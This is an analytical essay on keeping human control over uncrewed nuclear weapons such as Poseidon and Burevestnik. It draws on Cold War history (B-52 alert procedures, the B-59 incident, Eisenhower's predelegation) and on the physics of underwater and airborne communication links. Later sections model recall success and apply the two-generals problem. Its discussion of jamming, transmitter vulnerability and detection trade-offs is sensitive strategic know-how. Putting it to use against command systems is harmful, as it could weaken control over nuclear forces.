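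Other parts of the procedure depended on people, or at least on an aircraft that could land. A bomber that did not receive its order went home, which a one-way vehicle can't do. Crews could also obey a recall after receiving the order to attack. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the commander to alert his "manned retaliatory forces" that they might be recalled before they reached the target area.

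The crews' need to land also limited how long one decision could last. Commanders had to send out a new crew every day to keep bombers in the air, and could have ended the operation by not sending one. An uncrewed vehicle might stay out for weeks without anyone making a new decision. Its builders could set a similar limit by making its permission to operate expire, but a one-way vehicle would still need a safe way to end its wait.

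The Air Force memo went too far in claiming that a launch under this procedure would not carry "the slightest risk" if the alarm were false. Requiring a second order can prevent an unwanted attack, but keeping a nuclear weapon in the air is still dangerous. Burr notes that B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris in both places.

### What happened aboard B-59

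The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 is famous for preventing a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis. But its captain may have come close to ordering one, so the case is not a simple argument for having human crews.

Four submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. The crews suffered extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). On 27 October, American forces were hunting B-59, one of the four, and it had to surface that night because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, cannon fire and depth charges.

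What the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next is disputed. The National Security Archive (2022) gives the version of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. Ketov said that Savitsky believed the war had started, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

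Ketov was not on B-59. Three members of its crew also say that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided the issue in his only known public account, from 1997. He said that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed that he was at war, and that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. He did not describe his own part. He was angry that the story had come out, which gave him a reason to leave things out. Savitsky had died by then, and the report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention such an incident.

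The popular version is more definite. When the story spread in 2002, the National Security Archive's director told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The encyclopedia article *Soviet submarine B-59* states that three officers had to agree before the submarine could use its nuclear weapon, but adds that other commanders doubted that Savitsky had given the order. In Ketov's version, one officer persuades another, without a vote. The Archive's commentary states that the captain was authorized to use his weapons in wartime, which is hard to reconcile with a formal veto.

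It seems fairly likely that Savitsky called for the torpedo, since several people aboard supported the story and Arkhipov never plainly denied it. It is much less certain that Arkhipov's intervention prevented a nuclear war, because nobody can know whether the crew would have fired or how the Americans would have responded.

Even in Ketov's version, the crew was a source of both danger and safety. An exhausted captain misread the situation, and the man beside him read it correctly. The blocked stairway also helped, but a safety policy shouldn't rely on that kind of luck. An uncrewed vehicle that could strike only on a coded order from Moscow would have done nothing that night, because Moscow had not sent one. But a vehicle programmed to fire when its sensors detected an attack might have treated the explosions and gunfire as an attack, with no one aboard to recognise them as signals. B-59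 is therefore good evidence against letting a weapon fire on sensor data alone, and much weaker evidence against an uncrewed weapon that needs a release order.

A human check can also work far from the weapon. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a watch officer in the Soviet early-warning system, reported a malfunction when his instruments showed five incoming American missiles. The release-order rule still allows a check like Petrov's before the order goes out, but with no one like Arkhipov beside the weapon, there is no human check after the order arrives.

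### When officers had permission in advance

Leaders can also give part of the decision to other people. In predelegation, a national leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced newly public documents showing that American presidents had done this. Burr (2001) then published a partly censored text of Eisenhower's instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

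Eisenhower first gave permission to use nuclear weapons in air defence in the mid-1950s, and he approved a broader authorization in May 1957. Under the detailed instructions that followed, a few top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on the United States or a major assault on its forces abroad, if they had no time or no means to reach the President. They could not use nuclear weapons in response to a minor clash. The permission lasted only until they could reach the President or his successor.

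These limits still left commanders a lot of discretion. The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Burr notes that if a Soviet-led army had overrun those forces in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used them first.

Commanders also had rules for what to do if they lost contact with Washington. The Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to work out every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The instructions to the bomber commander, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, refer to an authenticated nuclear attack as well as a loss of contact. Censors have removed much of both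 texts, including what the bomber commander could do once those conditions were met.

An engineer could fairly easily write software to carry out parts of these instructions, such as trying every channel, checking for signs of an attack, and stopping if contact returns. But Eisenhower did not think the wording was enough. At a meeting in 1958 he said giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he later asked a senior defence official to meet them and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text.

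He was relying on people to understand what the instructions were for, but software has only the conditions that its builders wrote. An officer who loses contact with Washington can ask a neighbouring base whether it has the same problem, or find out that a transmitter has broken. The officer can also hold back when the conditions seem to apply but the situation makes no sense. A vehicle could have the same rule that its permission ends when contact returns, but the rule would have no effect without a working link.

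Predelegation is unsafe even when a human makes the decision, because an officer can panic, misunderstand his instructions or exceed them. Ford warns against handing the decision to junior battlefield commanders who are under stress and lack the wider picture, and he also opposes automatic release. Even so, the documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's predelegation instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, and unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements still existed.

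### Whether sending the vehicle out gives the decision away

This history helps to test the claim by Horowitz and colleagues that sending an uncrewed nuclear platform on patrol in effect delegates the decision to start a nuclear war. Their argument starts from the fact that no one is aboard to physically control the weapons. The platform's owners can encrypt its communication links and program it to fly home if the links fail, but these measures can't always guarantee control. Horowitz and colleagues cite the example of an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011.

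The comparison with Eisenhower's commanders supports the reply that a human still decides under the release-order rule. Those commanders could judge for themselves whether to attack, but a vehicle that waits for an authenticated order can't. The drone example does little to weaken this reply. It shows that a state can lose control of an uncrewed aircraft, which would be terrible if it carried a nuclear weapon, but not that the aircraft would then attack anyone.

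The reply holds only if, in practice, the vehicle cannot strike until it receives an order sent after launch. If its owners load the release order before launch, they have already decided to attack, whatever they call the order. The order must also identify the target, so that the vehicle doesn't choose it.

The order should expire as well. Suppose that in the earlier example the leaders send a release order on the fifth day, but the vehicle doesn't receive it until the seventh, after the ceasefire. The order is genuine and a human gave it, but it no longer reflects what the leaders want. If it were valid for only a few hours, the vehicle would reject it. The drawback is that some strikes the leaders did want would also fail to happen.

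The people who send the order must also use their own judgement. Horowitz and colleagues describe how American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The operators had final authority over firing but trusted mistaken signals from their automated radar. If a leader approves whatever a warning system recommends because he has only a few minutes and no other information, the release-order rule preserves his authority but adds little check.

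If a system meets these conditions, the delegation claim is wrong about the decision to start a war. It is right only in the narrower sense that a machine has to carry out the president's decision not to attack. When a president withheld the "go" word from a B-52, he relied on the crew to turn back. With an uncrewed vehicle, he would rely on software to hold its position or stand down.

The claim is about half right for a vehicle that strikes at a preset time. A person chose to attack, but reversing that choice depends on a communications link. The claim is right for a vehicle that strikes based on its sensor readings, because its owners have given it the kind of permission that Eisenhower gave his commanders, without a human commander to decide whether to use it.

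## Communication links to a hidden or distant weapon

Requiring a fresh order before a vehicle can strike keeps people in charge only if the order can reach the vehicle. Basic physics makes this difficult under water, but it is much easier in the air, at least until nuclear weapons begin to detonate.

Russia has not disclosed how Poseidon or Burevestnik receives messages, or whether either can receive them after launch. *Poseidon* (Lemmer, 2022) leaves open whether the underwater vehicle would stay in contact with Russian command and whether anyone could recall it. Anything more specific has to be inferred from physics and the links navies use for crewed submarines.

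### Why sea water blocks radio

Salt makes sea water conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters the water drives electric currents in it, the currents turn the wave's energy into heat, and the wave fades. Engineers measure the fading by the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the strength of the wave's field falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value. In a good conductor,

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

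where ω is 2π times the frequency f, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is its conductivity. For sea water with a conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, the formula reduces to about 252/√f metres, with f in hertz. Space Academy uses a rule of thumb that gives almost the same result, 250/√f.

The signal loses about 8.7 decibels (dB) over each skin depth. Every 10 dB of loss divides its power by ten.

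| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss per metre | Loss over 100 m | Loss over 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MHz (short wave) | 8 cm | 109 dB | 10,900 dB | 109,000 dB |
| 20 kHz (very low frequency) | 1.8 m | 4.9 dB | 490 dB | 4,900 dB |
| 82 Hz (extremely low frequency) | 28 m | 0.3 dB | 31 dB | 310 dB |

A submerged receiver can tolerate some signal loss. Singh and Pal (1993) explain in *Submarine Communications* that the signal and the natural radio noise around it weaken together with depth, so the message stays readable until the receiver's own electrical noise masks both. They put this limit at 8 to 10 metres for very low frequency signals and an antenna on the hull. Miasnikov, in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, gives a maximum of 20 metres for the same band and 200 to 300 metres for extremely low frequencies. By the formula, these depths correspond to losses of very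 roughly 40 to 100 dB.

At Poseidon's claimed depth of 1,000 metres, even the 82 Hz signal has lost about 310 dB, a factor of 10³¹ in power. A transmitter a million times more powerful would gain 60 dB, enough to reach only about 190 metres deeper. A lower frequency would reach further down, but it would carry even less information and need an even larger antenna. To receive a message, a vehicle at that depth would have to rise, trail an antenna, send up a buoy or use something other than radio.

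### Radio that gets through the surface

Very low frequency (VLF) radio, between 3 and 30 kHz, is the usual way to send orders to a submerged missile submarine. The waves travel thousands of kilometres between the Earth's surface and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A VLF channel typically carries up to a few hundred bits per second, so a short coded order takes seconds to send. The stations have masts around 300 metres tall and radiate about a megawatt of power, according to Singh and Pal.

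In the early 1990s Russia relied on five permanent VLF stations, from Molodechno in Belarus to Khabarovsk in the Far East. They broadcast continuously and could carry the codes that release a submarine's missiles. But Miasnikov notes that they did not cover the western Atlantic, the eastern Pacific or the remote southern oceans, so the gaps included the waters off both American coasts. A submarine whose missiles can cross an ocean has little need to go there, but a Poseidon sent to wait near an American port would have to. The network may have changed in the thirty years since, so the old gaps don't prove that coverage is missing today, but they are a reason not to assume it exists.

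Aircraft could fill such gaps. In 1985 the Soviet Union introduced a Tu-142 for this purpose with a trailing antenna several kilometres long, and Russia had 13 of them at the end of 1992. An aircraft can use less power than a shore station because it can fly closer to the receiver. But to get closer to a weapon waiting near a foreign coast, it would have to fly towards that coast during a crisis.

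Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio reaches much deeper and almost anywhere in the world. Russia has an ELF station, Zevs, on the Kola peninsula, and the United States ran a similar system until 2004. But ELF transmits data very slowly. The Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF* puts the American project's rate at between 0.0001 and 1 bit per second.

An early trial shows how slow extremely low frequency (ELF) communication is. In December 1972, two engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sailed from Naples on the submarine USS Tinosa with an experimental receiver. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* reports that the submerged submarine received a twenty-character message from the United States at 0.03 bits per second. At five bits per character, the message would have taken nearly an hour. The transmitter radiated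 less than one watt, and in the wider series of trials receivers decoded its signal more than 6,000 kilometres away. The main problem with ELF is therefore sending anything longer than a few characters, rather than covering long distances.

Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio carries data very slowly, so navies agree in advance on what short codes mean. One Russian code could tell every missile submarine to come up and receive an order to use its weapons, and another could order full combat readiness. In peacetime, Russia's ELF transmitter, Zevs, continuously sends a code meaning that the situation is normal, and a break in the code signals an emergency. ELF signals alert the crew that a fuller message is waiting on another channel.

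Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio is less useful for a vehicle that must verify a strike order, because it sends data so slowly. A 128-bit authentication code, an ordinary length in civilian cryptography, would take over an hour to send at 0.03 bits per second, or about two minutes at the top estimate of 1 bit per second. A shorter code would arrive sooner but be easier to guess. The vehicle could instead treat an ELF signal as a cue to rise and receive the full order by very low frequency (VLF) radio, as a submarine does.

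A 20-metre vehicle can receive signals on both bands but cannot carry an antenna large enough to transmit on either. An antenna much smaller than the wavelength radiates very little, and at 82 Hz the wavelength is about 3,700 kilometres. American engineers considered hanging a transmitting wire from a helicopter and looping one over a mountain before they settled on long buried wires.

### Raising an antenna

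An antenna at the surface lets the vehicle use short-wave radio and satellites, which offer far higher data rates and allow it to reply. The vehicle itself can stay submerged. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) suggests that underwater drones could release a small tethered module or buoy to send a short burst of data to a satellite or aircraft. A vehicle 1,000 metres down would need a tether more than a kilometre long.

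A submarine with a floating antenna can receive messages at depths of 120 to 150 metres, according to Miasnikov, but radar might detect the metal antenna from several tens of kilometres away. Davis notes in *The Next Leap Forward* that an uncrewed vehicle is more likely to be detected if it surfaces to send data by satellite. Towing an antenna also limits speed, so a Poseidon making its final run at 70 knots probably could not use one.

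A satellite might be able to send messages to a submerged weapon by laser. Sea water absorbs blue-green light less than other colours, and in 1993 Singh and Pal calculated that a blue-green beam from a satellite could reach a receiver about 700 metres down in the clearest water, or about 570 metres down when there was cloud. Even by their figures, the beam would not reach a receiver at 1,000 metres. They expected lasers to become vital for submarines in the near future, but no navy is publicly known to rely on such a satellite today.

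### Sound and cables

Sound travels through water far better than radio does, but slowly. At about 1,500 metres per second, it takes 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. A message to a vehicle 5,000 kilometres away would take 56 minutes, and a reply would take just as long. A Poseidon moving at 70 knots would travel about 120 kilometres before the first message arrived, and its own noise would probably make the message hard to detect.

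Acoustic links also carry less data over longer distances. Davis describes researchers in Buffalo, New York, who sent 200 kilobits per second through water, but only over 200 metres. Fast links need high-pitched sound, which water absorbs strongly, so Miasnikov puts their useful range at 10 to 30 kilometres. Low-pitched sound can travel thousands of kilometres in the deep sound channel, a layer between roughly 1,200 and 1,800 metres down. But echoes from the surface and the sea floor blur the signal and limit the data rate, and an opponent can jam it. A vehicle can reply by sound, but anyone with underwater microphones in the area may hear the reply and locate its source.

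A cable might be the best link to a weapon lying dormant on the seabed. Signals cross an ocean through optical fibre in a fraction of a second, and the weapon could report faults as well as receive orders. A station on the sea floor could relay messages by sound, so the weapon would not need a physical connection. Miasnikov says that patrol areas may contain such stations, which link submarines to shore. The American research agency DARPA has tested buoys linked by fibre-optic cable, though it intended them to restore communications for an aircraft carrier group.

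However, the cable is fixed in place, so an opponent who found it would have a good idea where to look for the weapon. Singh and Pal warn that an enemy could locate cabled sound transmitters in peacetime and destroy them quickly in a war. Once the weapon left for its target, it would also lose the link, or keep it only while within range of the nearest station.

| Channel | Reach | Data rate | Delay | Can the vehicle answer? | What it reveals |
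|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF radio | Thousands of km, to a depth of 10–20 m | Up to a few hundred bits per second | Seconds | No | Receiving emits nothing, but the vehicle or its antenna must be near the surface |
| ELF radio | Nearly worldwide, to a depth of 100–300 m | 0.0001 to 1 bit per second | Minutes to hours | No | Very little |
| Satellite through a buoy | Worldwide with suitable satellites | Thousands of bits per second or more | About a second | Yes | Radar may find the buoy, and receivers may locate a reply |
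| Underwater sound | 10–30 km for fast links, thousands of km for slow ones | 200 kilobits per second at 200 m, far less at long range | 11 minutes per 1,000 km | Yes, at limited range | A reply can give away the vehicle's position |
| Seabed cable or station | Thousands of km along the cable, then a short hop by sound | High on the cable, lower on the hop | Under a second on the cable | Yes | The cable or station marks the area |

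None of these channels allows the constant supervision that pilots give to armed drones in the air. Landreth and Pfau, two American submarine officers, first modelled underwater drones on aerial ones, with one operator for each vehicle, but concluded that underwater drones would not have the same continuous worldwide control. They expect operators to stay fairly close to their drones and to exchange only occasional status updates at longer range. They also assume that any use of weapons will still need a human continuously supervising the vehicle. A Poseidon an ocean away from its carrier could not be supervised in this way.

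### A missile in the air

The curve of the Earth limits radio contact with a cruise missile in flight, because most high-capacity radio travels in nearly straight lines. A common approximation for the maximum range in kilometres between two antennas is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. For a missile flying at an illustrative 50 metres, the range is about 70 kilometres from a 100-metre ground mast and about 440 kilometres from a relay aircraft at 10,000 metres. A missile flying straight at 930 km/h would cross the aircraft's entire circle of coverage within an hour, so staying in contact during a long flight would require a chain of aircraft or a satellite.

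Satellites can relay commands over long distances, but many communications satellites cover the polar regions poorly because they orbit above the equator, at a height where they appear fixed in the sky. From 75 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Novaya Zemlya, such a satellite is never more than about 6 degrees above the horizon, and hills could block its signal to a low-flying missile. Satellites in polar or elongated orbits cover the north better, and Russia has used elongated orbits for decades. Russia could therefore probably reach a missile over the Arctic by satellite if the missile carries a suitable antenna, but whether it does is not publicly known.

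Short-wave radio can also reach a distant weapon, because the ionosphere reflects the signal back to Earth and lets it cover thousands of kilometres in a few hops. It carries enough data for a coded order. But solar storms disturb it, especially at high latitudes, where a missile flying from Russia to North America might spend many hours.

Both routes could let the missile report its position and condition, although foreign receivers might pick up the transmission and track the missile. Receiving is less revealing because the missile can pick up a satellite signal without transmitting or changing height. It can therefore stay both in contact and hidden more easily than a submarine can.

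### Jamming and nuclear explosions

Jamming means broadcasting noise on the frequency that a receiver is trying to use. It is most effective when the jammer is close to the receiver and the friendly transmitter is far away. In a late-1980s article for the U.S. Naval Institute, William Holland, a retired American rear admiral, wrote that jamming became less of a worry for American submarines as their missiles gained range, because they could patrol nearer to their own VLF stations. A weapon that waits near its target is easier to jam, because it is thousands of kilometres from its owner's transmitters and close to the country with the most reason to jam their signals.

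A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids across a large region. The explosion also strips electrons from atoms in the upper air, and this ionized air can absorb short-wave radio signals for hours and distort satellite signals. Very long radio waves are generally less affected. Water would protect a submerged vehicle from the pulse, but not the headquarters or transmitter that had to send its orders.

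The transmitters are also targets, and American writers disagreed about how long theirs would last. A critic whose article the U.S. Naval Institute printed alongside Holland's cited the Navy's own statement that its fixed stations would have little or no endurance in a nuclear war. Holland replied that it would take many high-altitude explosions spread around the globe to disable them all, but he was mostly thinking of electrical disruption and accepted that an enemy could physically destroy the stations. The critic's point seems stronger for a long war, since the masts are large and do not move.

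Holland and the critic also disagreed about relay aircraft. Holland considered them close to invulnerable, because they fly random patterns over the ocean and send nothing that identifies them until they transmit. The critic pointed out that they still need fuel, maintenance and usable runways, so an aircraft might well survive the first day of a war but be unable to fly on the tenth. If its reactor and machinery keep working, a loitering weapon could therefore outlast the aircraft needed to communicate with it.

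The Navy described the ELF system that the United States built as a peacetime system that a single strike, an act of sabotage or a malfunction could silence. It was much smaller than the original plan, which called for an antenna tens of miles across with many backup transmitters. Singh and Pal thought a system with buried ELF antennas could keep working even after a substantial nuclear attack, which fits the original plan better than the smaller system.

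### Listening more often or hiding better

The owner of an underwater weapon has to give up some concealment to get more control. A vehicle that comes up every hour to listen for orders will receive them quickly, but searchers will have many chances to find it. One that listens once every three days is much harder to find, but it may act on a decision that its owners changed two days earlier.

The trade-off can be steep. Suppose, for illustration, that each trip towards the surface carries a 1% chance of detection and the vehicle waits for 30 days.

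| How often the vehicle listens | Longest wait for an order | Trips in 30 days | Chance that someone detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1 hour | 720 | Over 99% |
| Every 8 hours | 8 hours | 90 | 60% |
| Once a day | 24 hours | 30 | 26% |
| Every 3 days | 72 hours | 10 | 10% |

The actual risk per trip is not public, and it would differ greatly between an empty stretch of ocean and the approaches to a naval base. But even a small risk adds up over repeated trips. A vehicle built to wait for months would face that risk for as long as it stayed out, while a crewed submarine's patrol is limited in length. The time between trips also limits how quickly a recall could take effect.

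The trade-off is weaker if the vehicle can receive ELF signals, because it could then listen continuously at a depth of 100 or 200 metres and come up only when called. American submarines gained this ability in the 1980s. Before that, Holland writes, they had to stop and listen every eight hours or so, which left "a nagging doubt" about reaching them in time. ELF reception would also help a weapon lying on a shallow part of the seabed.

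But a vehicle at 1,000 metres would be too deep for it. Great depth makes Poseidon harder to pursue but also blocks communication, so if Russia wants to control it while it waits, it would probably have to keep it much shallower than that. This is an inference from the physics, and nothing public shows what depth Russia plans to use.

Replying is far riskier than listening. In the Second World War, the German submarine commander Karl Dönitz required every submarine to report by radio every night. The reports helped him gather submarines to attack convoys, but Allied stations located the transmissions and codebreakers read them. By 1943 the Allies could steer convoys away and send forces to hunt the submarines. Since then, navies have been reluctant to let submarines transmit.

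Engineers who build survey drones usually deal with poor links by making the vehicle more autonomous, so it needs to communicate less. The National Research Council recommended this approach in 2005. It makes sense for a drone that maps the sea floor, because the worst result of a bad decision is usually a lost vehicle or a useless map. Giving a nuclear weapon autonomy over the decision to strike would also reduce its need to communicate, but it would take that decision away from the people the link was meant to connect.

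### How missile submarines live with one-way links

Crewed missile submarines already spend most of their patrols listening without replying, so one-way links do not by themselves make a nuclear force uncontrollable. Holland compared the arrangement to a morning radio station that broadcasts livestock prices without needing each farmer to call back. An admiral who has ordered a submarine to its station assumes it is there unless it reports otherwise.

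His critic in the U.S. Naval Institute pair thought this was a poor way to fight a war. Until something explodes at the target, a president who orders a submarine to launch can't tell whether the message arrived, the missile left or the submarine even still exists. The sender also has to keep repeating the message, which further slows an already slow channel.

Whether a one-way broadcast is enough depends on the order. It can be enough for retaliation, because the submarine can wait safely while the sender repeats the message many times. A leader who wants to call off an operation needs confirmation that the order worked, which a one-way broadcast can't provide.

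Holland's argument that no news is good news also depends heavily on the crew. The crew can try to repair a broken antenna. If the repair fails, the captain can leave his patrol area and report the fault from a safer place, giving up some secrecy because he judges that headquarters needs to know. Silence from a crewed submarine is therefore some evidence that the people aboard think things are in order. An uncrewed vehicle might be silent because everything is in order, or because its receiver failed a month ago and the software didn't detect the fault.

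The United States also trusted crews to make up for weak communication links. When it fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, it left them off submarine missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, explained that a submarine deep under water might not receive the unlocking code. In 1985 Commodore Theodore Lewin told Congress that the launch machinery still did not require a presidential unlock, and that procedures and crew screening prevented an unauthorized launch.

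China may face a similar choice. Zhao (2018) argues in *Tides of Change* that doubts about its submarine communications could lead it to predelegate launch authority to submarine crews, which would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew to entrust with that authority.

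## Stopping or recalling a weapon already under way

A recall order has to travel over the same unreliable links as a strike order, and it must arrive before the point of no return, the last moment when an order can still prevent the detonation.

Poseidon's owners might lose their last chance to stop it when it starts its run to the port, because it probably can't tow an antenna at 70 knots. In the earlier example, that is about four hours before it arrives. Burevestnik could still receive an order to stop until its final minutes if it carries a satellite receiver.

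Recalling a vehicle that is still waiting for a release order only ends its wait. A vehicle is harder to stop if it has already accepted a release order or left base with a preset time to strike.

### The steps of a recall

In the version of the ceasefire example where the vehicle will strike on the tenth day unless it receives a recall, its owner has to act after the ceasefire to save the port.

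Before leaders can decide to recall a vehicle, they have to know that it has been launched. If a subordinate launched it without permission, they may not know. The physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a system for destroying nuclear missiles after launch, which began with detecting the launch. Early-warning satellites spot the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile but would miss a cruise missile. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) therefore suggested giving cruise missiles a small transmitter to report their launch by satellite. The report could come after a delay, to avoid revealing the launch site.

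The leaders also need the authority to stop the weapon. Frankel argues that only people who can order a launch should be able to order the missile's destruction, and that if the authority to launch passes to a lower level, the authority to destroy must pass with it. Otherwise an officer could start an attack that he had no power to stop. A government that took over during the war might have the authority to end the attack but lack the codes to do it.

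Next, staff have to turn the decision into a message that the vehicle will accept as genuine. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) says the American command system was designed to enable nuclear use quickly, not to block it. A recall would need its own codes and staff who had practised sending it. If the enemy has destroyed the headquarters that held the only copy of those codes, the recall fails at this step.

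To recall the weapon, one transmitter has to send the recall and all the others have to stop sending earlier orders. A relay aircraft that missed the news of a ceasefire might go on repeating an earlier release order for hours, so the vehicle could receive the recall first and the release order second. A serial number on every message would let the software recognise the newer order, if its builders had programmed it to check.

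The vehicle receives a recall order only if its receiver is active and within reach of the signal. Its software then has to check the message. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) notes that rule-based software can fail in conditions its rules do not cover. Two valid but contradictory orders could be such a condition.

The builders also have to choose how strict the check should be. A very strict check might reject a genuine recall because of a few garbled characters, while a loose one might accept a forgery. Accepting a forged recall loses the owner a weapon, but rejecting a genuine one could let the weapon destroy a city after a ceasefire. That is a good reason to make the vehicle accept a recall more readily than a strike order, though a government that fears losing its deterrent might well choose the opposite.

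After accepting the recall, the vehicle has to carry it out with machinery that may have gone weeks without maintenance, and then report the result. In a bomber, the crew received, checked, obeyed and acknowledged a recall, and could deal with a fault at any step.

### The chance of success

A simple model shows how the chance of a successful recall depends on the number of attempts. It is only an illustration, because the real probabilities are secret or unknown. Suppose that n listening periods remain before the point of no return, and that the recall gets through in each with probability p, independently of the others. The recall fails only if every attempt fails, so

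chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.7, the order has a 70% chance of getting through in one listening period and a 97.3% chance over three. In the ceasefire example, the leaders have four days, which allows about twelve attempts if the vehicle listens every eight hours, but one or two if it listens every three days.

If the government sent out six vehicles, it has to recall all of them. The chance that all six get the message within three periods is 0.973⁶, or about 85%. So even with links that seem very good for a single vehicle, there is about a 15% chance that at least one does not get the message in that time.

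If there is also a 20% chance that something blocks every link to every vehicle for the whole time, the recall can work only in the other 80% of cases. The chance of recalling all six vehicles after three periods then falls to about 68%.

| Listening periods left | One vehicle, independent failures | Six vehicles, independent failures | One vehicle, with a 20% chance that all links are blocked | Six vehicles, with a 20% chance that all links are blocked |
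|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 12% | 56% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 85% | 78% | 68% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 80% | 80% |

A fourth listening period would raise the chance for six vehicles from 68% to 76%, about as much as halving the risk of a total blockage. But no number of periods can raise it above 80%, because listening again doesn't help if the transmitters are gone or nobody has the codes. To do better, the owner has to make a total blockage less likely, for instance by using different kinds of link and storing copies of the codes in several places.

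Shared causes also make the worst outcome far more likely. The chance that all six vehicles miss the recall in three periods is about 4 in 10 billion if failures are independent, but just over 20% with the shared cause. Independent failures would usually leave one vehicle out of reach, while a destroyed headquarters or a software error common to the whole fleet could leave all six out of reach.

A single vehicle has the same problem if one fault affects all its listening periods. Suppose tests show a 70% success rate. Three attempts would raise the chance of success to 97.3% if every receiver works 70% of the time, but would leave it at 70% if 70% of the receivers always work and the rest never do. The owner can tell these cases apart only by testing the same vehicles repeatedly, ideally after a long wait at sea. Until then, the owner should not put much trust in the 97.3%.

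### Knowing whether it worked

A reply from the vehicle would tell the leaders that it had received the recall, but replies can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, or the two-generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills above an enemy in a valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might catch, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

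General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He can't tell whether it arrived, so he waits for an acknowledgement. General B sends one, but he knows A won't attack without it, so he needs to know it arrived. A then has to acknowledge that message, and so on. Each message that gets through adds at most one layer of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, then B knows that A knows that B knows it.

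Halpern and Moses prove that this never ends in certainty. Suppose that some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a fixed number of messages. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver would have to attack even if it had not arrived. The generals could therefore do without the last message. The same argument removes the message before it, and eventually all of them, until B has to join an attack that he has never heard of. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general result that when delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication.

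Allowing a small risk of disagreement makes the problem solvable, but reducing that risk takes many messages. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses a method in which one side picks a random number between 1 and R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in its messages. Each side acts only if it knows the number and has built up at least that many layers of knowledge. The two sides finish at most one layer apart, so they disagree only if their layer counts differ and the random number equals the higher count. The chance of this is at most 1 in R.

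Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that if an opponent chooses which messages to block without seeing the random number, no method can guarantee a risk below 10% in ten rounds, or below 1% in a hundred. If the messages travelled 5,000 kilometres by underwater sound, a hundred rounds would take almost four days.

A recall can still succeed, even if the leaders who sent it don't know that it has. The generals have a hard problem because each will act only if he is certain that the other will too. A vehicle only has to receive one valid recall and obey it, and it can do that without knowing what its owners know.

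A single authenticated reply would be enough to show the leaders that the vehicle had received the recall, although they couldn't be sure in advance that the reply would reach them. For a hidden underwater weapon, the more immediate problem is that it may be unable to reply, or may reveal its position by replying. The reply would also need to confirm that the vehicle had disabled the warhead, because the vehicle could receive the order without carrying it out.

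Uncertainty about a recall matters most when the leaders have to tell someone else about it. On the seventh day of the example, they might honestly tell the opponent that they have sent the recall and think it probably worked. If the chance that it worked is 97.3%, as in the model, there is still about a 1 in 37 chance of an explosion at the port. The opponent could reasonably evacuate the port, hunt for the vehicle or keep its own nuclear forces on alert, any of which might endanger the ceasefire.

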